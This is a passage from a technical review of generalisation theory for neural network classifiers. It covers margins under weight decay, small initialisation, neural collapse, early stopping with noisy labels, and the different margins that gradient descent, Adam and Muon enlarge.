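When λ is zero, any direction with equal margins has zero loss, however small those margins are. When λ is positive, the loss decreases as μ²/(σ² + λ) increases, so directions with large, nearly equal margins have lower loss. The table compares a direction in which every gᵢ equals 0.1 with one in which every gᵢ equals 0.05.

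| Weight decay λ | gᵢ = 0.1: ρ, output margin, loss | gᵢ = 0.05: ρ, output margin, loss |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10, 1, 0 | 20, 1, 0 |
| 0.001 | 9.1, 0.91, 0.09 | 14.3, 0.71, 0.29 |
| 0.01 | 5, 0.5, 0.5 | 4, 0.2, 0.8 |

With any weight decay, no network fits its targets exactly, but the direction with the larger normalised margin has the lower loss. The last row shows that a smaller ρ goes with a larger margin only when the weight decay is weak. Under strong weight decay, the direction with the smaller margin has the smaller ρ, because its outputs end up further from the targets.

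This mechanism favours the largest margin that all the examples can share, which may be less than the largest minimum margin a classifier can achieve. On the original two points, the exact fit has a normalised margin of 0.447, while a classifier that lets z₂ overshoot reaches 1. Xu and colleagues avoid the problem by assuming that the network is flexible enough to give every example the largest possible margin at once. This assumption is the deep-network counterpart of every example being a support vector. It is plausible for a network with far more weights than examples, but they don't prove it.

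### Why a small start could have the same effect

Without weight decay, the argument depends on the initial value of ρ. Let ρ₀ be the smallest product norm at which the network can fit its targets exactly. If the inputs have length at most 1, no gᵢ can exceed 1, so ρ₀ is at least 1. In practice it is much larger. In the experiments of Xu and colleagues, the largest gᵢ was about 0.002, so ρ₀ was around 500.

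Suppose training starts with a small ρ and a positive average margin. Then ρ grows, and training cannot fit the data exactly until ρ reaches ρ₀. The solutions near ρ₀ have the largest margins and are the first that training can reach, so it may settle at one of them before ρ grows further.

Poggio and Liao wrote that ρ grows steadily until it reaches such a solution. Xu and colleagues allowed for temporary falls, and showed that these increase the margins. Combining the equations for the loss and for ρ gives

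J = 1 − ρ(μ + ½ dρ/dt).

Gradient flow cannot increase the loss, so if ρ begins to fall, the expression in brackets must grow. Since dρ/dt has become negative, the average margin μ must rise.

Starting with a large ρ removes this advantage, because many exact fits exist at large ρ. If the last hidden layer has at least as many units as there are training examples, the final layer can usually fit the targets with little change to the earlier layers. Xu and colleagues also describe a continuous family of exact fits. For example, if the last hidden layer's output for each example points along the final layer's weights, up to the sign of the label, turning those weights by 60 degrees halves every output, and doubling ρ restores the fit. The new network has half the normalised margin but still has zero loss, so gradient descent without weight decay would stay there.

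Starting with small weights plays a similar role in linear models, but for a different reason. If a linear model's weights start at zero, the solution has no component perpendicular to the training inputs, so it is provably the exact fit with the shortest weight vector. For a deep network, the argument concerns the order in which solutions become reachable as ρ grows. It doesn't show that the weights will point in the right direction when ρ reaches ρ₀.

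### What the argument assumes

The equation for ρ is exact for gradient flow on this model, but it leads to a large margin only if training converges to a good solution. Xu and colleagues assume that the loss falls to zero when there is no weight decay. They cite a convergence proof for gradient descent, but it requires a smooth activation function, which excludes the ReLU, and inputs with at least as many dimensions as there are training examples. CIFAR-10 images have 3,072 dimensions, far fewer than the number of training images.

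They show that if the loss falls to zero, the speed at which ρ and the V_k change also tends to zero. They call this convergence, but a speed that tends to zero doesn't by itself guarantee convergence. For example, ln t grows ever more slowly but without bound.

Training could also stop at a point with a positive loss. The analysis assumes that the randomness of stochastic gradient descent, or restarting the optimisation, avoids such points. Even with weight decay, gradient descent may not reach the smallest ρ, because the shape of the set of near-exact fits may trap it elsewhere. Poggio and Liao had expected training with both normalisation and weight decay to converge to the "absolute minimum norm", but the later paper claims only a bias towards small ρ.

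The model describes weight normalisation, but practitioners mostly use batch normalisation. Xu and colleagues note that batch normalisation leads to better solutions and call the reason an open puzzle.

### A bound for convolutional networks

For networks that fit their targets exactly, the main term of the general margin bound becomes 2(ρ + 1) times the Rademacher complexity of the normalised networks. Of two such networks with the same architecture and training data, the one with the smaller ρ has the better guarantee, though not necessarily the lower test error.

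Xu and colleagues made this bound much smaller for convolutional networks by using the norm of each layer's filter instead of the norm of its full weight matrix. A filter is a small set of weights that the layer applies at many positions in the image. The full matrix repeats the filter once per position, so with 100 positions its Frobenius norm is ten times that of the filter.

They worked out a simple case in which the filters have two weights and don't overlap, and each layer halves the number of positions. The new bound is about 180 times smaller than the one for the full matrices with five layers, and about 190 million times smaller with ten. They only sketched the extension to overlapping filters, which most image classifiers use.

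### The CIFAR-10 experiments

Xu and colleagues tested the account by training networks to distinguish two classes of CIFAR-10, using 10,000 training images and 2,000 test images. The main network had four convolutional layers, two fully connected layers and about 3.5 million weights.

The results on ρ itself mostly fit the theory. During training, the margins of the training examples moved closer together, as the formula for the loss predicts. Networks trained with weight decay had larger normalised margins than those trained without it, whose final margins varied with the size of the starting weights. Poggio and Liao had also found that the outcome depended strongly on the starting weights unless they combined batch normalisation with weight decay.

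However, the experimental values do not match the equations. The normalised margins were between about 0.002 and 0.005, and the weight decay was usually 0.001. With these values, the equilibrium formula gives output margins of at most 0.024, but the networks' outputs came close to their targets of 1. The weight decay in the experiments therefore cannot have acted exactly like λ in the equations, and the experiments test only the theory's qualitative predictions.

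The evidence on test error is more mixed. In one experiment, Xu and colleagues replaced 20%, 40%, 60% or 80% of the training labels with random ones. As this share rose, the networks needed a larger ρ to fit the labels, and test error rose as well. This is the expected pattern, but it is weak evidence that margins explain generalisation. Wrong labels make the data harder to fit and also give the network less to learn from, so they would raise both ρ and test error even if neither affected the other. (With entirely random labels, the network failed to converge.)

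A better test keeps the data the same and changes only the size of the starting weights. The table gives the fitted relation between test accuracy and 1/ρ, the normalised margin at an exact fit. Each point is an average over ten runs.

| | With weight decay | Without weight decay |
|---|---|---|
| Sizes of starting weights compared | 4 | 5 |
| Slope of accuracy against 1/ρ | −19.0 | −2.9 |
| R² | 0.94 | 0.004 |
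| p-value | 0.031 | 0.92 |

With weight decay, networks with larger margins had lower test accuracy, the opposite of what the margin account predicts. Without weight decay, there was no relation. Four points are too few to establish a reversed relation, and the differences in margin were small. The paper's summary is inconsistent with this result, because it reports an anticorrelation between margin and test error, as the margin account predicts. Still, the experiment does not support the idea that a larger margin improves a network trained on the same data.

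Xu and colleagues point out that an upper bound is compatible with such a result, since a network can do better than its guarantee. But a bound that allows either outcome doesn't explain why one occurs rather than the other. They conjecture that the margin, combined with the sparse connections of convolutional networks, may be enough to explain generalisation.

The bound was also about ten times too large to guarantee anything for the main network, trained on sets of different sizes. Bounds based on counting the weights are usually much larger. For a three-layer network with about 20,000 weights and non-overlapping filters, the bound was close to informative, depending on the value of a constant.

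### No function of the weights describes the bias exactly

The small-start argument does not extend to the claim that gradient descent from near zero in general selects the exact fit with the smallest norm. Vardi and Shamir (2020), in *Implicit Regularization in ReLU Networks with the Square Loss*, proved that minimising a function of the weights cannot exactly describe which fit is selected, even for a single ReLU neuron, σ(w·x). If gradient flow from zero always ended at the exact fit that minimises some function R(w), then R would have to take the same value at all non-zero weights, so minimising it would not favour one non-zero fit over another.

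Their proof uses three inputs, (3, −1, 0), (4, 2, 0) and (0, γ, γ), with targets 16, 18 and 0. The weights (5, −1, s) fit all three whenever s is zero or negative. The first two outputs are 16 and 18, and the third input gives a negative number, which the ReLU turns into zero. The shortest exact fit has s = 0, but gradient flow ends at a value that depends on γ:

| γ | Final value of s |
|---|---|
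| 0 | 0 |
| 1 | between −0.045 and −0.035 |
| 2 | between −0.12 and −0.10 |
| 5 | between −0.22 and −0.20 |

At first, the neuron gives a positive output on the third input, and training lowers the third weight to correct it. Once the output reaches zero, the neuron switches off on that input and the third weight stops changing. The size of γ determines how far the weight has moved by then.

All these endpoints fit the data for every γ, so R would have to take the same value at each of them. Rotating and rescaling the example gives many other pairs of weight vectors at which R would have to be equal, and chaining these pairs together shows that R would have to be constant on all weight vectors except zero.

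For a network with one hidden neuron, vσ(w·x), gradient flow from near zero keeps |v| and ‖w‖ almost equal. Vardi and Shamir found that R could favour weights with this balance, but had to take the same value for all balanced networks. Since balanced networks can have any product norm, the smallest ρ cannot exactly describe where training ends. This second result relies on an assumption about where gradient flow converges, which they supported with simulations but did not prove.

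There is also a positive result for a single neuron. If gradient flow starts from zero and reaches an exact fit, its weight vector is at most twice as long as w*, the shortest one that fits exactly. The neuron's output never decreases as w·x grows, so gradient flow never moves the weights further from w*. They start at distance ‖w*‖ from w* and end no further away, so their length is at most 2‖w*‖. If w* is short, this bound gives a useful guarantee on new data.

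In the example, at γ = 5, the norm of the final weights is less than 0.1% above the minimum for an exact fit. The theorem also requires R to work for all possible targets, not just the +1 and −1 of classification. It therefore does not rule out the approximate bias towards small norms that Poggio and Liao describe, and they note that their account is consistent with it. Vardi and Shamir suggested looking for approximate descriptions, or for rules that depend on the training data as well as the weights.

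### Neural collapse under both losses

Papyan, Han and Donoho found a pattern in deep classifiers trained with cross-entropy beyond the point of zero training error, which they called neural collapse. It concerns the outputs of the last hidden layer, or features, and has four parts:

- The features of all training examples in a class converge to the same vector, the class mean.
- The class means, measured from their overall average, become equally long and point as far apart as possible.
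- The final layer's weights for each class line up with that class's mean.
- The network assigns each input to the class with the nearest mean.

With two classes, the centred means point in opposite directions. With C classes, the cosine of the angle between any two means is −1/(C − 1), so the angle is about 96 degrees for ten classes.

Hu and colleagues cite work by Han and others that found the same pattern under the square loss. Xu and colleagues derived the pattern from their equations and observed it in a network trained on two classes of CIFAR-10.

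For two classes, the derivation is brief. Let h(x) be the features of an example with label y and normalised margin g, and let V be the final layer's normalised weights. A step of stochastic gradient descent on this example alone moves V in proportion to

(1 − ρg)(y·h(x) − gV).

If training has converged, this must be zero for every example. Weight decay keeps ρg below 1, so the second bracket must be zero. The features of each example are then gV or −gV, depending on its label. Since the margins are also equal, each class has collapsed to a single point. Without weight decay, an exact fit makes the first bracket zero, so the equation doesn't constrain the features.

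The proof by Xu and colleagues assumes that training converges to a point where every small batch of examples has a zero gradient, although they describe it as needing no additional assumptions. In the same paper, they show that with weight decay, such convergence would force every weight matrix to have a rank of at most 2, which is too low to fit most datasets. They conclude that stochastic gradient descent keeps fluctuating and that the collapse is only approximate.

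Neural collapse cannot explain why the two losses give good accuracy, although it might seem to explain why they give similar accuracy, since both lead to the same arrangement of features. The derivation does not depend on the size of the margin, and it predicts collapse for random labels too. Papyan and colleagues confirmed this prediction on CIFAR-10 with random labels, where a network can learn nothing useful about new images.

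The square loss and cross-entropy do not always produce similar features in practice. In the ImageNet comparison by Kornblith and colleagues, the square loss grouped images of the same class much more tightly than cross-entropy did. However, they chose when to stop training by accuracy on held-out images, whereas neural collapse describes what happens when training continues long after the network has fitted its data.

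### Convergence rates without margin growth

Statisticians have another explanation of why the square loss can work for classification, and it doesn't involve margins on the training examples. Let η(x) be the average label of inputs like x, so η(x) = 0.6 means 80% of them have the label +1. The best possible classifier predicts the sign of η(x), and the function with the lowest expected square loss is η itself. If a network approximates η well enough, its output will usually have the right sign.

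Under the hard-margin condition, |η(x)| is above some fixed δ for practically every input, so almost no input is close to ambiguous. This is a condition on the data, not the network. A network f can then disagree with the best classifier only where f differs from η by more than δ. If the mean squared distance between f and η is 0.001 and δ is 0.5, f disagrees with the best classifier on at most 0.001/0.25, or 0.4%, of inputs.

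Tepakbong, Zhou and Zhou (2025), in *Super-fast rates of convergence for Neural Networks Classifiers*, used this condition to bound how quickly the excess test error, which is the error above that of the best classifier, falls as the number of training examples n grows. Classical bounds often fall like 1/√n, so 100 times as much data makes them ten times smaller. They proved bounds that fall like n^(−a), where a can be arbitrarily large if η is smooth enough. At a = 2, 100 times as much data makes the bound 10,000 times smaller. They also proved that no method can do much better under the same assumptions.

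However, the theorem requires η to be extremely smooth. For two-layer networks with a sigmoid-type activation and ordinary weight decay, the formula gives a rate faster than 1/n for ten-dimensional inputs only if η has more than 590 continuous derivatives. For ReLU networks, the theorem needs the less standard assumption that fixed-depth networks can approximate η unusually well on the data. These rates therefore show what is possible under ideal conditions, but are of little use for predicting how fast error falls for real images.

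The theorem also concerns networks that minimise the penalised square loss exactly, with their largest weight as small as possible, and gives no reason to expect gradient descent to find them. Hu and colleagues had earlier proved a result that includes the training algorithm. It covers very wide networks with one hidden layer in the neural tangent kernel regime, where the weights move so little that training behaves like a kernel method.

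In their setting, a gap separates the two classes, but the boundary between them can be complicated. With a wide enough network, gradient descent on the square loss gives a classifier that makes no errors on new data, except with a probability that shrinks exponentially as n grows. This holds with vanishing weight decay or none. They proved that the learned boundary stays at least a fixed distance from the data, which is a large margin in the space of inputs. They expected their findings to extend beyond the kernel regime, but their proof depends on that regime, where networks do not learn new features as practical deep networks do.

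## Training that stops before the limit, and other optimisers

Even for exponential-type losses, the margin account's theorems describe gradient descent that runs for ever, but real training stops after a limited time and often uses another optimiser, such as Adam. When training labels are noisy, stopping early can give much better predictions than training to the limit. Other optimisers increase other kinds of margin, so explaining generalisation also requires identifying which margin matters for test error.

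### Early stopping with noisy labels

In *Benefits of Early Stopping in Gradient Descent for Overparameterized Logistic Regression*, Wu, Bartlett and colleagues (2025) compared early stopping with the limit for a linear classifier trained on the logistic loss. In their model, the inputs are Gaussian, and an input x has the label +1 with probability 1/(1 + e^(−w*·x)), where w* is the true weight vector. Labels near the boundary are therefore almost random, and every classifier makes errors on new data. The training data are still separable, even with noisy labels, because the inputs vary in at least as many dimensions as there are training examples.

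Wu and colleagues measured both the test error and the logistic risk, which is the average logistic loss on new examples. Unlike the test error, the logistic risk depends on how confident the classifier is. Suppose that 80% of inputs of some kind have the label +1:

| Output | Predicted probability of +1 | Logistic risk | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.39 | 80% | 0.50 | 20% |
| 10 | 99.995% | 2.0 | 20% |
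| 100 | almost exactly 100% | 20 | 20% |

On separable training data, gradient descent makes the weights grow without limit, so the logistic risk goes to infinity. The mean squared gap between the predicted and true probabilities also stays above a positive constant.

Well-timed stopping avoids both problems. Wu and colleagues proved that every learning problem of this type has a stopping time at which the logistic risk approaches its lowest possible value as the training set grows. The test error then approaches its lowest possible value too.

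The proof controls complexity in a classical way, by bounding the length of the weight vector. As explained earlier, gradient descent on a convex loss with a small enough step size never moves the weights further from a vector with lower loss. Let u be w*, or its most important part if w* is very long. Training stops when the training loss first falls to that of u. If the weights start at zero, they stay within ‖u‖ of u until then, so their length is at most about 2‖u‖. The Rademacher bound for linear classifiers with weight vectors of limited length then applies, however many weights there are.

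Early stopping also resembles weight decay. After t steps of size η, the weight vector is within 45 degrees of the one that minimises the average training loss plus ‖w‖²/(2ηt), and it is between about 0.59 and 3.41 times as long. Stopping earlier therefore acts like a stronger penalty.

The stopping time in the theorem depends on w*, which nobody knows in practice. The guarantee therefore holds for the best stopping time, which practitioners can only approximate, for instance by watching accuracy on held-out data.

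In a simulation with 1,000 training examples and 2,000 features, the variance of feature i was 1/i², and w* had 100 entries equal to 1 and the rest equal to 0. The best possible classifier would mislabel about 29% of new examples. With suitable early stopping, the logistic risk and the test error came close to their lowest possible values, but both rose once gradient descent began to fit the whole training set.

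### The cost of getting every noisy label right

The growth of the weights explains the infinite logistic risk but not the higher test error, because test error doesn't depend on the length of the weight vector. A rough calculation shows where the extra errors come from. Suppose there are D features, each with variance 1, and only a few affect the label. A fixed share of the n training labels will contradict the signal in those few features. The classifier can fit these examples only if the remaining features contribute enough to its output to outweigh the signal.

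If the signal weights have length 1, the squares of these added outputs must sum to an amount proportional to n. Let b be the length of the remaining weights. When D is much larger than n, the sum is at most about Db², so b must be at least of order √(n/D). On a new example, the remaining features add a random output of typical size b, which changes some predictions near the boundary.

Wu and colleagues studied the case where D is a constant multiple of n ln n. The limit on b is then of order 1/√(ln n), so increasing n from 1,000 to a trillion only halves it. They proved that the excess test error of any classifier that labels the whole training set correctly falls at best logarithmically with n. Such a classifier therefore needs exponentially many examples to reach a small excess error, whereas with early stopping polynomially many are enough under mild conditions.

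This lower bound covers both the maximum-margin classifier and any exact fit under the square loss. The excess error comes from fitting noisy labels, whichever loss is used. Wu and colleagues conjecture a worse result for the maximum-margin classifier, that its excess error never vanishes, especially when the variances of the features fall off quickly.

The theorem implies that, with enough data, a well-stopped classifier beats every classifier that fits the whole training set. The well-stopped classifier must therefore get some training examples wrong, so its smallest margin is negative. This is awkward for the margin account, because the theorems about margin growth after separation don't apply to such a classifier.

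Wu and colleagues cite several papers proving that maximum-margin classifiers can still do well despite noise in other settings. One example is the earlier model of Muthukumar and colleagues with n³ features, where test error can fall to zero despite random label errors. This fits the rough calculation, because √(n/D) is tiny when D is n³, and the noise is spread over so many weak features that it hardly affects a new example. Even in these cases, the predicted probabilities become far too extreme in the limit.

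### How much this matters for deep networks

The theorem concerns linear classifiers with fixed Gaussian features, while deep networks learn their features. The amount of label noise also matters, and the simulation's 29% is much higher than the rate in CIFAR-10. Wide residual networks reach about 96% test accuracy on that dataset, so random errors can hardly affect more than 4% of its labels.

Without noise, long training does little harm in linear models. Schliserman and Koren (2025), in *Multiclass Loss Geometry Matters for Generalization of Gradient Descent in Separable Classification*, assume that one linear classifier gives all data, old and new, a margin of at least γ. For a suitable class of exponential-type losses, they proved that after t steps the average loss on new data is at most of order

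1/(γ² × the smaller of t and n),

apart from logarithmic factors, including one in the number of classes. For losses that meet only a weaker smoothness condition, the bound grows in proportion to the number of classes, and they proved that this dependence is unavoidable. In either case the bound stops improving once t exceeds n, but further training makes it worse by logarithmic factors at most.

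Test accuracy hardly fell during Lyu and Li's long MNIST runs, which is consistent with this. Wu and colleagues' result is therefore a strong argument against treating the maximum-margin limit as the general reason for good predictions, but it doesn't show that practical networks lose much accuracy by approaching that limit.

### Partial alignment comes early

Bao argued in August 2026 that the maximum-margin direction can matter in practical training even though the direction of the weights converges so slowly. He proved that, for linear classifiers on separable data, gradient descent partly aligns with the maximum-margin direction long before the asymptotic rate applies. The proof follows the angle between the weights and this direction throughout training, and also covers starting weights that point away from it.

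However, the guaranteed alignment is weak. If the inputs have length at most 1 and the largest possible margin is γ, the cosine of the angle to the maximum-margin direction is guaranteed to reach only about γ. The guaranteed cosine rises to √γ at best, when the average label-multiplied example lies almost exactly along the maximum-margin direction. For γ = 0.1, these cosines are 0.1 and 0.32, which correspond to angles of 84 and 72 degrees.

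If the weights start at zero, it is easy to show that their cosine with the maximum-margin direction is at least γ from the first step onwards. The weights are always a sum of label-multiplied examples with positive coefficients, and each of these examples has a component of at least γ along that direction and a length of at most 1. Bao's result is valuable because it goes beyond this bound and covers other starting points.

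Alignment can be much better than the theory guarantees. In simulations with 50 points in two dimensions, a margin of 0.1 and starting weights close to zero, the cosine reached 0.32 after 39 steps and 0.999 after 195. Bao lists the gap between theory and simulation as an open problem and explains that his geometric argument alone can't close it.

The starting point matters a great deal here. In the earlier example with label-multiplied points (1, 0) and (3, 1), suppose training starts from the weights (0, 5). With the inputs scaled to length at most 1, γ is 0.32 and √γ is 0.56. The cosine passes 0.32 after about 4 units of time and 0.56 after about 29, but takes more than 10⁴⁸ units to reach 0.999.

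Early alignment also gives little support to the idea that exponential-type losses are special. At zero weights, the exponential, logistic and square losses all push the weights in the same direction, the sum of the examples, each multiplied by its label. The losses differ later in training. In the same two-point example, the weights started at zero and, under the square loss, passed almost exactly through the maximum-margin direction before moving away from it.

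### A different margin for each optimiser

Gradient descent is one member of a family called steepest descent. A method in this family chooses, among all small steps of a given size, the one that lowers the loss most. The choice depends on how the method measures the size of a step:

| Measure of size | Method | Effect of a step |
|---|---|---|
| Euclidean length | Gradient descent | Changes each weight in proportion to its gradient |
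| Largest absolute entry | Sign descent | Changes every weight by the same amount, up or down |
| Sum of absolute entries | Coordinate descent | Changes only the weight with the largest gradient |
| Largest spectral norm of any layer | Spectral descent | Changes each weight matrix equally in all its directions |

Tsilivis and colleagues proved that each steepest descent method increases the margin defined by the norm it uses to measure its steps. Lyu and Li's results on the smoothed margin and KKT points also hold for steepest flow (the limit of infinitely small steps), provided that the weights are measured in that same norm.

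The proof follows the earlier one for gradient flow, but replaces the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality with the general inequality relating a norm on the parameters to its dual norm on the gradients. Because the two norms must match, the theorem does not guarantee that a method will increase the margin measured in any norm other than its own.

These margins can lead to different classifiers even with a single training example. Suppose a linear classifier is trained on the label-multiplied input (3, 1). From zero weights, gradient descent moves along (3, 1), sign descent along (1, 1) and coordinate descent along (1, 0). Each direction has the largest margin under its optimiser's norm. The sign descent classifier gets a new example with label-multiplied input (1, −2) wrong, while the other two get it right.

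### Adam and Muon

Adam keeps two running averages for every weight, one of its recent gradients and one of their squares. It changes the weight by the step size times the ratio of the first average to the square root of the second. If a gradient changes slowly, this ratio is close to +1 or −1, and Adam behaves like sign descent. Muon, a newer optimiser, averages the gradients of each weight matrix and then adjusts the result so that it stretches all its directions equally, which makes it a form of spectral descent with momentum.

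*The Implicit Bias of Adam and Muon on Smooth Homogeneous Neural Networks* (Gronich and Vardi, February 2026) proves that these resemblances carry over to the margins. In the limit, Adam reaches a KKT point of the problem of maximising the margin relative to the largest absolute weight, while Muon does so for the margin relative to the largest spectral norm of any weight matrix.

Practitioners often use Muon for weight matrices and Adam for the remaining weights. The norm that defines the margin is then the larger of two numbers: the largest absolute value among Adam's weights, and the largest spectral norm among Muon's matrices multiplied by the ratio of Adam's base step size to Muon's. Changing this ratio therefore changes which margin training enlarges, although people normally choose step sizes for other reasons.

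The theorem makes several strong assumptions. The weights must converge in direction to a limit with a positive margin, which Ji and Telgarsky proved only for gradient descent. The network must be smooth in its weights, which excludes ordinary ReLU networks but allows a squared ReLU. The step size must also shrink faster than t^(1/L − 1), where t is the time and L the order of the network. That means faster than t^(−0.5) for two layers and t^(−0.98) for 50 layers.

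In experiments on MNIST and CIFAR-10, the optimisers mostly ranked as the theory predicts, and the pattern also held for ordinary ReLU networks. One exception was that sign descent with momentum reached a larger margin relative to the largest weight than Adam did. This is plausible because Adam only approximates sign descent.

### Adam's margin depends on the step-size schedule

This theorem doesn't cover constant or slowly shrinking step sizes, which many people use. Gronich and Vardi showed in *Watch Your Step* (November 2026) that Adam behaves differently with such step sizes. They considered step sizes proportional to t^α, where α = 0 gives a constant step size and more negative values give faster decay.

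| Order of the network L | Margin relative to the largest weight | The same, under an extra condition | No fixed margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | α below −0.5 | −0.5 to 0 | α above 0 |
| 3 | α below −0.67 | −0.67 to −0.17 | α above −0.17 |
| 50 | α below −0.98 | −0.98 to −0.48 | α above −0.48 |

The extra condition is that the gradient's direction converges to a direction with no zero entries. With a constant step size, any network of order above 2 falls in the last column.

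The change comes from Adam's average of squared gradients, which discounts old gradients at a fixed rate. With the common decay factor of 0.999, this average can't shrink by more than 0.1% per step, however small the new gradients are. If the step size decays slowly enough, the gradients eventually shrink slightly faster than the average can. The ratios between different weights' averages then become fixed at values that depend on earlier gradients.

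From then on, Adam behaves like gradient descent with momentum and a separate, fixed relative step size for each weight. It still increases a margin, but this margin is divided by a weighted Euclidean length whose weighting depends on the history of the run. The forgetting rate also sets the speed of training. At 0.999, the training loss eventually falls about tenfold every 4,600 steps, almost regardless of the schedule.

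Gronich and Vardi proved that no fixed measure of size describes all these limits. They showed that when Adam trains a linear network with one unit per layer on the same two examples, changing only the starting weights can lead it to a continuous range of directions. If all such limits were KKT points for minimising some function of the weights, that function would have to be constant. For wider linear networks, they proved the same for every convex function, which rules out all norms. Vardi and Shamir had used a similar argument for a single ReLU neuron trained with the square loss.

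These results omit a small constant, usually 10⁻⁸, that practical versions of Adam add to the denominator. Once the gradients are small enough, this constant dominates and Adam behaves much like ordinary gradient descent. Tsilivis and colleagues saw the transition in two-layer networks trained on a pair of MNIST digits. After the networks fitted the data, the margin relative to the largest weight first grew and then shrank, while the Euclidean margin slowly began to grow. The second phase began only once the training loss fell below 10⁻⁷. By then test accuracy had long stopped changing, and ordinary training would probably have ended.

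The theorems therefore give different answers for the same network and loss, depending on the schedule, the added constant and how long training lasts.

### Which margin controls complexity?

A large margin limits complexity only relative to some measure of the weights, and the best measure depends on the data. The Rademacher calculation used earlier for linear classifiers shows how much the choice of measure can matter. Suppose two datasets each have 50,000 training examples with 10,000 features, and every feature is +1 or −1. In the first, a single feature always equals the label, and the classifier uses only that feature. In the second, each feature independently equals the label 60% of the time, and the classifier averages them all, so almost all its margins are above 0.15.

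The table gives the complexity term of the margin bound, at a margin of 1 for the first classifier and 0.15 for the second.

| Measure of the weights | One decisive feature | 10,000 weak features |
|---|---|---|
| Sum of absolute weights | 0.04 | 0.27 |
| Euclidean length | 0.89 | 0.06 |
| Largest absolute weight | 71 | 0.05 |

A bound close to 1 or above guarantees nothing. With one decisive feature, only the sum of absolute weights gives a useful bound, and coordinate descent enlarges the margin measured that way. With many weak features, the other two measures give better bounds. An optimiser can therefore keep enlarging the margin it maximises without improving any useful guarantee.

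To explain why a network trained with Adam predicts well, the margin account would need to show that Adam's margin suits the data, which is hard to do in general if that margin depends on the history of each run. In Zhang and Louis's runs, stochastic gradient descent and Adam gave similar test error but moved the ratio of path norm to margin in opposite directions, which adds to the difficulty.

### Comparing the test error of different maximisers

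The main experiments in the two 2026 papers on Adam report margins, not test error. Tsilivis and colleagues compared test accuracy in a setting designed to favour one margin. They generated labels with a small ReLU network that had few non-zero weights, then trained wider networks with one hidden layer to reproduce them. Coordinate descent favours solutions with few non-zero weights, so they expected it to predict best, followed by gradient descent and then sign descent.

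Each method enlarged its own margin after fitting the training data, and the methods ranked as expected on each margin. Coordinate descent also produced more networks with good test accuracy. Among those networks, however, good accuracy did not always go with a larger margin of the relevant kind, which weakens the apparent support for the margin account.

To test the cause more directly, they trained networks with gradient descent until the networks fitted all the training data, then switched to another method. If late margin growth were responsible for the differences in accuracy, the switch should have reproduced most of them. Switching to coordinate descent improved accuracy only slightly, far less than using it throughout. Switching to sign descent reduced the margin that coordinate descent enlarges, but test accuracy stayed about the same or fell slightly.

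The setting is small and artificial, so the results don't establish what happens in large networks. But the switch isolates the phase of training that the margin theorems describe, while most studies correlating margins with test error don't. Tsilivis and colleagues concluded that larger margins were unlikely to be the sole cause of large gains in accuracy here, and that the early stage of training, before the network fits its data, seemed important.
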